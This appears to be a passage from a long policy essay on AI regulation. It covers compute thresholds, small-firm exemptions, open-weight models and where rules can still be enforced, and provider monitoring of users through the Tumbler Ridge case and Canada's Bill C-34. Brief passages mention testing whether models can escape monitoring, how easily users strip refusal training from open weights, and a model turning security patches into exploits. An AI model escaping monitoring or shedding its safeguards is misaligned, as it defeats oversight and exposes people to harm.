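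A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing power gets cheaper, because more developers exceed it with models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such forecasts may be too high, but the number is very likely to rise. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

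No single threshold, set as a number of computing operations, exempts small firms while still covering all the models legislators were originally worried about. Raising the threshold helps the developers of ordinary models, but it also exempts more models that are as capable as the ones that caused the concern. Lowering it covers those models again, but also covers many small firms.

American politicians and companies are now having this argument over a federal bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft by Anthropic would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that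 leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, weaken the comparison because they suggest that some frontier models are less than ten times above the threshold, and possibly not above it at all. But Sacks's worry about small firms doesn't depend on that estimate, because startups will reach the threshold if it stays fixed while computing power gets cheaper.

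The American chip threshold has the same weakness. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The threshold of 12 million TPP therefore shrinks by about 70% a year relative to the largest site.

### Thresholds by capability or by company

A law could set its threshold by what a model can do instead of by counting operations. Kaplan favors something like this for agreements among leading developers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes a proposal to test both what a finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring, and to measure how much of the development of new AI systems is done by AI. Outside evaluators would have access to the developers' internal processes.

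Kaplan was answering OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers already track this single number, but later training can add a lot of capability without changing it. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

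Testing a model's capabilities measures its danger more directly, but it suits large developers better than small ones. A developer learns the result only after paying for the training. A small firm would have to run the tests to prove that it was exempt from them, which defeats much of the purpose of an exemption. Scores also depend on the test's setup, such as the instructions and how much computing power the model may use to answer, so a developer that wanted a low score could probably get one.

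*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes a compromise that uses compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold triggers a notification and closer examination, and the results determine which precautions the developer must take. This partly answers Sacks, because a low threshold does little harm to a startup if crossing it means filling in a form, though it would do much more if crossing it meant hiring an audit team.

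Thresholds by company are the easiest to administer. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and it measures a company's size just as accurately when algorithms improve. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product has almost no revenue, so SB 53 would not require it to have a safety plan, whatever it trained. A revenue test on its own would also cover a supermarket chain that had trained a small model to forecast demand.

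A legislator could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it also exempts older models as larger ones are trained, even though the older models are no less dangerous than before. California instead requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

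### Splitting and aggregation

People can stay below any threshold by dividing one large activity into several small ones. The United States used to admit parcels worth up to $800 free of duty. The number of such parcels rose within about a decade from around 140 million a year to more than 1.3 billion, partly because online retailers sent each order straight from abroad instead of importing goods in bulk. Most of this was legal. The government ended the exemption in 2025.

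Lawmakers respond with aggregation rules, which say what to add together before comparing the total with the threshold. SB 53 combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and it includes later fine-tuning in a model's training compute. The November 2026 rule adds up linked data centers. The example rule already counts a company's subsidiaries, but if it exempted small numbers of decisions, it would also have to count decisions over a year so that nobody could reset their total each week.

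A rule that adds up everyone using a shared system can go too far. It would treat forty independently owned restaurants with the same brand and recruitment software as one employer. Regulated companies will also reorganize themselves to suit the rule. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the sites count as linked, and whether to keep the computing power that serves restricted customers separate from the rest. That is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how much can depend on the definition of "linked".

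A company can also relabel an activity instead of splitting it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which uses of computing power make AI more capable, so that a law or voluntary agreement could limit them. They wanted a definition that would still apply when companies reframed their work to avoid it, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They treat activities that use very little computing power as negligible. This is reasonable when the aim is to limit total computing power, if a company can't describe one large project as many negligible ones.

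### Finding out who is small

A supplier can apply an aggregation rule only if it knows which accounts belong to the same customer. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they have to add up what one person pays in during a day. They can do this only because they know who their customers are. A model provider that sells to anyone with an email address and a card does not know this, so it cannot add up one customer's use across several accounts.

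An exemption can therefore require suppliers to verify who their customers are, even when the law doesn't mention such a duty. Suppose that in the hypothetical country with 100,000 covered organizations, another 1.9 million smaller ones use AI. Suppliers have to check the size and ownership of all 2 million to find out which ones the example rule covers, so 95 percent of the checks fall on organizations the rule was meant to exempt. The bakery avoids the review procedure, but it still has to prove that it has ten employees and isn't a subsidiary of a supermarket chain.

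The problem remains whichever default suppliers use. If they treat every customer as covered until it claims the exemption, small customers have to identify themselves to get it. If they exempt every customer until its account shows heavy use, a large customer can stay exempt by spreading its use across several accounts, possibly with different suppliers. To detect this, suppliers would have to share a common identifier for each customer, and someone would then hold a record of which organizations use which AI services and how much.

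Suppliers could collect less information about the organizations they serve. If the tax office certified each organization's size, suppliers would not see its payroll or list of owners. The certificate would have to be tied to a particular organization, or a large company could use a small one's. Another option is to drop the exemption for duties that are easy to meet, such as the sign-off lock. The bakery would then have to click through a review step when it hires, which may bother it less than an ownership check.

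Very high thresholds largely avoid the problem. Fifteen customers with 50 H100s each have just under 12 million TPP in total, so a host that wanted to detect splitting could check the ownership of only those customers with 50 chips or more, which would exempt almost all ordinary customers. Under the November 2026 rule, however, BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers' ownership more thoroughly than that.

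### When small users add up

Whether an exemption defeats the purpose of a rule depends on how the harm arises. The case for limiting delegation is that the harm is cumulative, so if small users are exempt, the limits do not cover their combined effect.

That total can be large even if each user is tiny. Many quantities, such as wealth and city sizes, roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few members hold most of the total. If use of AI for covered decisions does too, the share that the top fraction p of users accounts for is

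p^(1 − 1/α),

where α measures how equal the distribution is. If the top 20% account for 80% of use, α is about 1.16 and the exponent about 0.139. The shares are then:

| Users the rule covers | Use the rule covers | Use left out |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 38% | 62% |
| Top 1% | 53% | 47% |
| Top 5% | 66% | 34% |
| Top 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Top 50% | 91% | 9% |

A rule that exempts 99% of users therefore also exempts 47% of the use. If there are 100,000 organizations, the 1,000 covered by the rule each make about 110 times as many decisions, on average, as each exempt one. Legislators find it easy to exempt all the smaller organizations because any single one looks negligible.

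Nobody has published the distribution of AI decisions across organizations, so these figures are illustrative. If use were more concentrated, with the top 20% of organizations making 90% of the decisions, exempting all but the top 1% would leave out 26% of decisions. The table also assumes that nobody reacts to the rule. If exempt lenders undercut the others, as in the example of the 200 lenders, the share left out would grow, and the covered lenders would have a good reason to demand an exemption too.

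The threshold for a limit on delegation should therefore probably be low. Exempting the smaller half of organizations loses only 9% of coverage and spares them the expense. However, suppliers then have to sort many customers near the threshold. A legislator could reduce that work by requiring the sign-off lock in everyone's software but asking only large users to keep logs for inspectors.

Exemptions work much better when only large actors can cause the harm. If a certain danger arises only from models that take at least 10^26 operations to train, a law can exempt everyone who uses less and still cover that danger. Almost no bakery, school or startup will ever come near that threshold. But the threshold works only for a while, because training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with one thirty-sixth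 of the computing power.

An account's size does not indicate the risk of harms that one small user can cause in a single act. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent may need only a few answers from a model, which would cost a few cents. A provider that exempted its smallest accounts from safeguards against such requests would exempt the customers it knows least about.

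## Open-weight models and AI run on one's own machines

A model provider can refuse a dangerous request from any account, but people who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't need an account. Once they download the file of trained parameters, no company sees or logs their prompts, and none can suspend their access. A developer that later finds a flaw in the model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

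Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published model, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Many users, though, want open-weight models because no provider is involved. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company, and nobody else can alter or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it.

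Governments also lose control of a model once its weights are released. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. No government could have an open-weight model switched off for everyone, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

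### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have had equally good models before releasing them, which would make the real gap wider. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

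The gap seems to be wider in hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew again over the summer.

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a personal computer. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of 18 H100 chips. A top gaming card has room for about 40 billion parameters.

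Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. An August 2025 analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and reproduced by Longterm Wiki, found that models able to run on a gaming card costing under $2,500 match the frontier after 6 to 12 months. The delay in practice may be longer, according to the analysis, because developers more often tune small models to the tests. Users with less hardware also give up more capability. In September 2026 scores on a widely used index, reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model of any size was three points below the closed leader, the best for a single server was ten points below, and the best for a single chip was 23 points below.

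This loss hardly matters for the example rule, because ranking job applications doesn't require a frontier model. If a gaming card takes ten seconds per application, the retailer can process its 400 applications in just over an hour. At the same speed, the online lender with 12 employees could process a year's 200,000 loan applications in 23 days.

### How much use runs on open weights

Open-weight models' share of use has grown quickly on the services that publish figures. Vercel runs a gateway that software developers use to send requests to many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models accounted for about 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026, 29% in June and a record 62% on August 22. On OpenRouter, a similar service, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Mozilla notes that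 seven of those eight came from China.

Neither service represents the whole market. Both attract developers who compare prices and switch models easily, and their data excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. It also excludes local use, because requests to a model running on a laptop don't pass through a gateway.

The open-weight traffic in these figures therefore runs on some company's servers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Developers have practical reasons to leave hosting to someone else. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the difficulty of deployment.

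### Which chokepoints remain

Publishing a model's weights makes limits harder to enforce through providers, even for customers who continue to use one. A law could give Fireworks, a model provider, the same duties as OpenAI. But many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one provider's checks can switch to another without changing models.

Users who do without a provider can run the model on a rented server, on their company's own cluster or on a laptop.

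| Where the model runs | What fits | Who can still intervene | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's service | The largest models | The provider, at any time | Prompts and answers |
| Rented server | The largest models | The cloud host, at any time | Customer, payments, chip-hours |
| Company's own cluster | The largest models, at a high price | The chip seller, before delivery | Buyer and number of chips |
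| Laptop or gaming PC | Up to about 40 billion parameters | The website with the weights, before the download | An IP address, perhaps an account |

A cloud host can end a rental, but it can't normally tell which model a customer has installed. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a 2025 draft order that would still have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials stopped the order because they feared that regulation would hold back innovation. Hosts facing that liability would probably have refused the models, for the same reason that banks drop risky customers.

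A company with its own cluster deals with its chip seller only once, when it buys the chips. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, so few small firms will buy their own cluster. But a retailer that only wants to rank job applicants can buy a single server, and the order would not look unusual.

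On a laptop, no supplier has any control after the download, and the user can pass the file on with a memory stick.

If the retailer buys its recruitment software, the application maker can still enforce limits in all of these settings. A sign-off lock works the same way whether the model runs in a data center or on a computer in the retailer's office. The retailer could avoid the lock only by finding a vendor willing to leave it out or by writing its own software around a downloaded model, which coding agents have made much easier. An inspector could still visit the retailer and ask who reviewed the rejections.

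### Duties on developers before release

A developer fully controls an open-weight model until it publishes the weights, so regulators could require safety tests before then. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the risks of ordinary use are the same whether or not a company publishes its weights, and that a model that fails its assessment should be illegal. Just Security's article likewise proposes requiring tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control as a condition of access to the American market.

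The US has a voluntary review program for advanced models, but the government hasn't published its terms. MacCarthy understood it to exclude open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports more narrowly that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply to open-weight models too.

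Critics object that testing open-weight models is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. They can, but the provider of a closed model can notice the fine-tuning and stop it. A better option for developers of open-weight models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because a user who wants the model to have that knowledge must then find the material and train the model on it.

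None of this would help with the example rule. Comparing CVs takes only ordinary reading ability, and a model without it would be useless for almost everything else. The review the rule requires also happens outside the model, so the developer can't build it into the weights.

### Pressure on a website that hosts weights

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, came under pressure in 2025 because people used some of its models to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

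The pressure came largely from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai first banned some kinds of sexual content and stopped creators from earning money on images of real people. This did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site lost card payments from May 23, so users could no longer buy credits for generating images.

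On May 22, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person. In its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), the site said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, it also cited new laws in the US and Europe. The ban covered innocent pictures as well as pornographic ones, which fits gatekeepers' tendency to refuse too much.

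404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. They had begun organizing an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first signaled changes. In July, under pressure from the payment companies, another site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that creators were running out of easy places to host such models.

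The result resembles the campaign against online pharmacies. The pressure made the models harder to find and profit from but did not eliminate them. The reports don't measure how many fewer abusive images people made, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

Civitai could at least recognize the models it had to remove, because a model built to imitate an actress is useful only if its label names her. A website enforcing the example rule would have no such label to look for, because the language model that some people use to reject applicants is the same file that others use to translate recipes.

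### Training compute and foreign developers

Cloud hosts can identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model, but some capable open-weight models have needed relatively little. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. A data center may provide 758 H100s to Chinese companies without triggering the November 2026 rule, and those chips could do that much training in about seven months. Controls on computing power can slow the development of new models but don't affect those already published.

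American and European regulators also can't reach the leading open-weight developers, except where those developers want to do business in their markets. Webster writes that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights but has so far chosen not to. Open releases win users around the world for Chinese technology, and they help startups that have too few chips to serve all their customers. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already monitors Chinese internet users closely. A cyber threat to China's own interests might change it, Webster thinks.

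In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered imposing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, adding them to a trade blacklist, and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration backed down after the technology industry protested. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) confirms that none of the developers was on the blacklist by mid-October.

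MacCarthy thinks a ban on particular dangerous models would work better than people expect, because American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud hosts, and ordinary companies would avoid an illegal model. Offshore data centers would remain out of reach, so he wants an agreement with China on a few narrow dangers. Both governments have reason to fear an engineered virus, for example. Rules on delegation would be a poor subject for such an agreement, because China gains nothing if a British retailer's managers have to read CVs themselves instead of leaving them to AI.

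### How much use stays under the rule

Suppose providers carry a share *s* of covered use before a rule takes effect, and a share *d* of that moves to places where no provider enforces the rule. The share that stays under the rule is

*s* × (1 − *d*).

If providers carry 85% of use and 30% of it moves away, this is 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595, or about 60%. Of the other 40%, 15 points were never with a provider and about 25 left because of the rule. These numbers are invented, and the result changes a lot with them:

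| Share with providers at the start | 10% moves | 30% moves | 60% moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 67% | 38% |
| 85% | 77% | 60% | 34% |
| 60% | 54% | 42% | 24% |

Researchers would have to ask a representative sample of organizations where the models behind their hiring, lending and purchasing decisions run to replace the first number. Token counts are a poor substitute for this survey, since a programming agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than a recruiter does in a year. To replace the second number, researchers would have to follow the same organizations before and after a rule took effect and compare them with organizations in a country without such a rule.

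The American restrictions of June 2026 came close to such a test. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported growing interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, and the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway rose from 28% on June 24 to 62% two months later. But Kimi K3 came out during those two months at a much lower price than comparable models, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the restrictions and how much to a good, cheap product. The figures also show customers switching models while still using providers.

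The formula probably overstates the rule's effectiveness. Companies that already review their decisions have no reason to move, while those that want to avoid review have a strong one, so the 60% that stay would account for less than 60% of the violations. The share that moves may also grow, because at 60% coverage, 80 of the 200 lenders described earlier could undercut the rest.

### Whether the gap is tolerable

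Some critics conclude that open weights defeat enforcement through providers. They can point out that the rule would burden honest customers while anyone determined to break it could download a model. They also expect governments to respond by extending the controls from providers to cloud hosts, then to websites that host weights, and finally to personal computers. The options the US government considered in 2025 and 2026 went as far as cloud hosts. Controlling what people run on their own laptops would require the kind of monitoring that enforcement through providers was supposed to avoid.

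Defenders reply that delegation on a large scale takes a lot of computing power, which is true of agents that work all day. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one simulated cyberattack. A model with 100 billion active parameters would occupy an H100 for about 14 hours if it had to process that many tokens from scratch. A company with 1,000 agents each doing that much work every day would need nearly 600 chips, although reusing earlier calculations could reduce the number considerably. A cloud host or chip seller would notice a customer of that size. The argument fails for short decisions such as loan approvals, since the online lender needs only one gaming card.

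The gap matters more when a single violation could be catastrophic than when the harm depends only on the total number of violations. Suppose ten people try to use a model for an attack that could kill thousands, and enforcement has a 60% chance of stopping each of them. On average it stops six, but the chance that it stops all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If lenders use AI to decide loans without review, stopping six in ten removes most of the harm, as long as competition doesn't push the compliant lenders to evade the limit too. Regulators can reduce the harm further by inspecting lenders directly, whatever model they use.

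Even when one violation could be catastrophic, a delay still has some value. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent as time for defenders to prepare, and they may need all of that time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

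In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favor building resilience over restricting access to AI. They argue that limits on who may have powerful AI become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build, and that a society relying on such limits is unprepared when they fail. Concentrating AI in a few companies also creates single points of failure. They prefer defenses near the point where harm would occur. For example, a model has no information about whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud, but an email service can filter suspicious messages whatever program wrote them.

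Open models can help with defense, too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks such benefits are overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Resilience is least convincing where no good defense exists yet, as with a new virus, but it is more promising for the example rule. A rejected applicant could have the right to an explanation from the person who reviewed the file, even if the employer's model ran on a laptop.

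In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and tie protections to demonstrated harms. The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, though he is more pessimistic. He expects criminals to misuse open models, but also expects the first attacks to be limited and governments to ban the models soon afterwards. On this view, society should act in advance only against dangers for which waiting until the first instance would be too late, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

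Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a small attack might not come before a very large one. Waiting is also risky because a ban adopted after the first attack can stop the next release but can't recall the model the attacker used.

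## Whether providers end up watching users for the state

People who run a model on their own laptop escape a provider's rules and also its monitoring. Everyone else's prompts pass through a company's computers, and critics of enforcement through providers expect the state to take advantage of that. Their objection has four premises:

1. A firm that is liable for what its customers do will monitor them.
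2. Monitoring creates records, such as flagged conversations, reviewers' notes and lists of banned people.
3. Police, ministries and courts demand those records once they know that a firm has them.
4. The constitutional limits on searches bind the police but not the company, so users have less protection than if the police had done the monitoring.

If all four hold, the government gets a surveillance system that it could not lawfully have built itself.

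The legal scholar Jack Balkin has described how the first premise works for speech. In what he calls collateral censorship, the state makes one party liable for what another says, and the liable party silences the speaker to protect itself. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), Balkin argued that governments increasingly control speech through the companies that carry it instead of punishing speakers. A company has little reason to defend a stranger's words, and the user gets no trial before losing the account. A company must also read what people write in order to block any of it, so this kind of censorship requires surveillance. Balkin includes informal pressure, because companies often cooperate to stay on good terms with officials.

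### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, for conversations involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

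On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself. The attack injured another 27. After her name became public, OpenAI found a second account she had used, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave it to the police.

O'Leary's letter of February 26 described looser criteria for referrals. OpenAI could now refer someone who showed other signs of imminent violence, even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its automated flagging should be.

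This seems to support the first premise, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria several months earlier, so at least some of the change probably came before the shooting. The new promises followed a meeting with Canadian ministers, and no statute or court had required them. That fits Balkin's point about informal pressure better than it fits an explanation based on liability.

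The lawsuits could also make providers liable for not reporting users. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). It argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has argued that the case belongs in British Columbia because it concerns the province's own police, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation. Whether a call eight months before the attack would have prevented it depends largely on what those institutions would have done.

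By November, families, survivors, the province and the school district had filed 41 lawsuits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. The company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

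The scale is also different. A therapist might see 50 patients and know each well, but a provider with the same duty toward a billion strangers could meet it only by having software read everything they write.

The case also shows how keeping records leads to demands for them. OpenAI refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) reported that in September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were parts of the conversations, without disclosing its sources. In early December, The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported that a US federal judge had ordered the records released with most redactions removed. The judge rejected OpenAI's claim that federal communications privacy law applied to the accounts.

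Few people would object to victims' families seeing these conversations, but litigants can also obtain the records of people who have nothing to do with a case. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order applied to new conversations until late September.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

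In June 2026, Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). It would cover social media and chatbots with more users than a threshold to be set by later regulations. A chatbot counts only if the public can use it and it can simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify, while the retailer's recruitment software would not.

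The main duties relevant to a case like Tumbler Ridge are:

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human on the line. The same applies to suicide and self-harm.
- The operator must take adequate measures against the chatbot encouraging violence.
- The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP and what information they should provide.
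- The operator must give the Commission a safety plan that includes its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of times it did so.

The bill does not require an operator to notify the police. The guidelines would describe when an operator should, and the words "if any" allow it to have no criteria. OpenAI's decision in June 2025 would therefore probably not have broken the law, although a court hearing a negligence claim might use the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does. The bill also does not require operators to search their services for harmful content, though regulations could make them use technology that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material.

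But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who threatens violence unless software checks every message for threats. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not chatbot conversations, nearly all of which are private. Operators must also keep the records needed to determine whether they are complying. Test results and counts of interruptions could satisfy this requirement, but a cautious operator might keep the conversations too.

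Penalties for violations could reach $10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). An opinion article, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear duties and large fines give chatbot companies every incentive to do more than the law requires. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), which is more sympathetic to the bill, describes a similar worry that the fines may lead social media companies to take a broad view of what counts as hate speech, even though the bill doesn't require them to remove it.

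The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November, and on December 5 it had one day of public testimony left before turning to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority and can decide which amendments pass. The Commission doesn't exist yet, and Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition member who cited government estimates that a working regulator would take 12 to 18 months or more.

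### What providers already send to the authorities

OpenAI's published counts suggest that the authorities learn far more from providers' own reports than from government requests for data. In the second half of 2024, governments made 71 requests for user data, and OpenAI disclosed data from 132 accounts. In the first half of 2025, the company sent about 75,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, up from 947 a year earlier.

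Neither figure includes referrals for threats of violence, which Bill C-34 would make operators disclose to the Commission. Both figures predate Tumbler Ridge, and current numbers are probably higher. Requests in particular could grow a lot. Police have used Google search histories and emails for many years, and Google receives several hundred thousand government requests a year worldwide.

The reports to NCMEC show both the benefit and the reach of provider monitoring. Many concern images that match known abuse material. Software rarely misidentifies these images, but threats of violence are much harder to recognize.

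### A billion users and a thousand dangerous ones

Suppose a provider has a billion users, and one in a million is planning serious violence. Its software detects 90% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Of the 1,000 dangerous users it finds 900, but it also flags

0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1 million

people who aren't dangerous. Fewer than one in 1,100 of the people it flags is planning violence, even though the software is right about 99.9% of users. Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases.

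A false alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Most of them are no danger to anyone else, but a filter for violence has to distinguish them, along with novelists and angry teenagers, from people who might hurt others.

Human review removes most of the false alarms. If each flag takes ten minutes, a million flags take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 full-time reviewers, which a large provider can easily afford. The number of remaining mistakes depends on how strict the reviewers are. Suppose that under lenient criteria reviewers confirm 90% of the flags on dangerous people and 1% of those on harmless people, while under strict criteria they confirm 50% and 0.1%.

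| Stage | Dangerous people | Harmless people | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred under lenient criteria | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Referred under strict criteria | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |

Moving from strict to lenient criteria means reporting 360 more dangerous people to the police and 9,000 more harmless ones, or 25 harmless people for each dangerous one. OpenAI moved in this direction when it stopped requiring a target, means and timing. Whether the lenient criteria are better depends on what the police do. A chance of preventing a massacre justifies a phone call to a worried parent, but armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis can get that person killed.

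These rates are invented, and real reviewers might do much better or worse. But in both rows of referrals, human review protects harmless people from the police by having the company's staff read private conversations from about a million of them, nearly all of whom will never find out.

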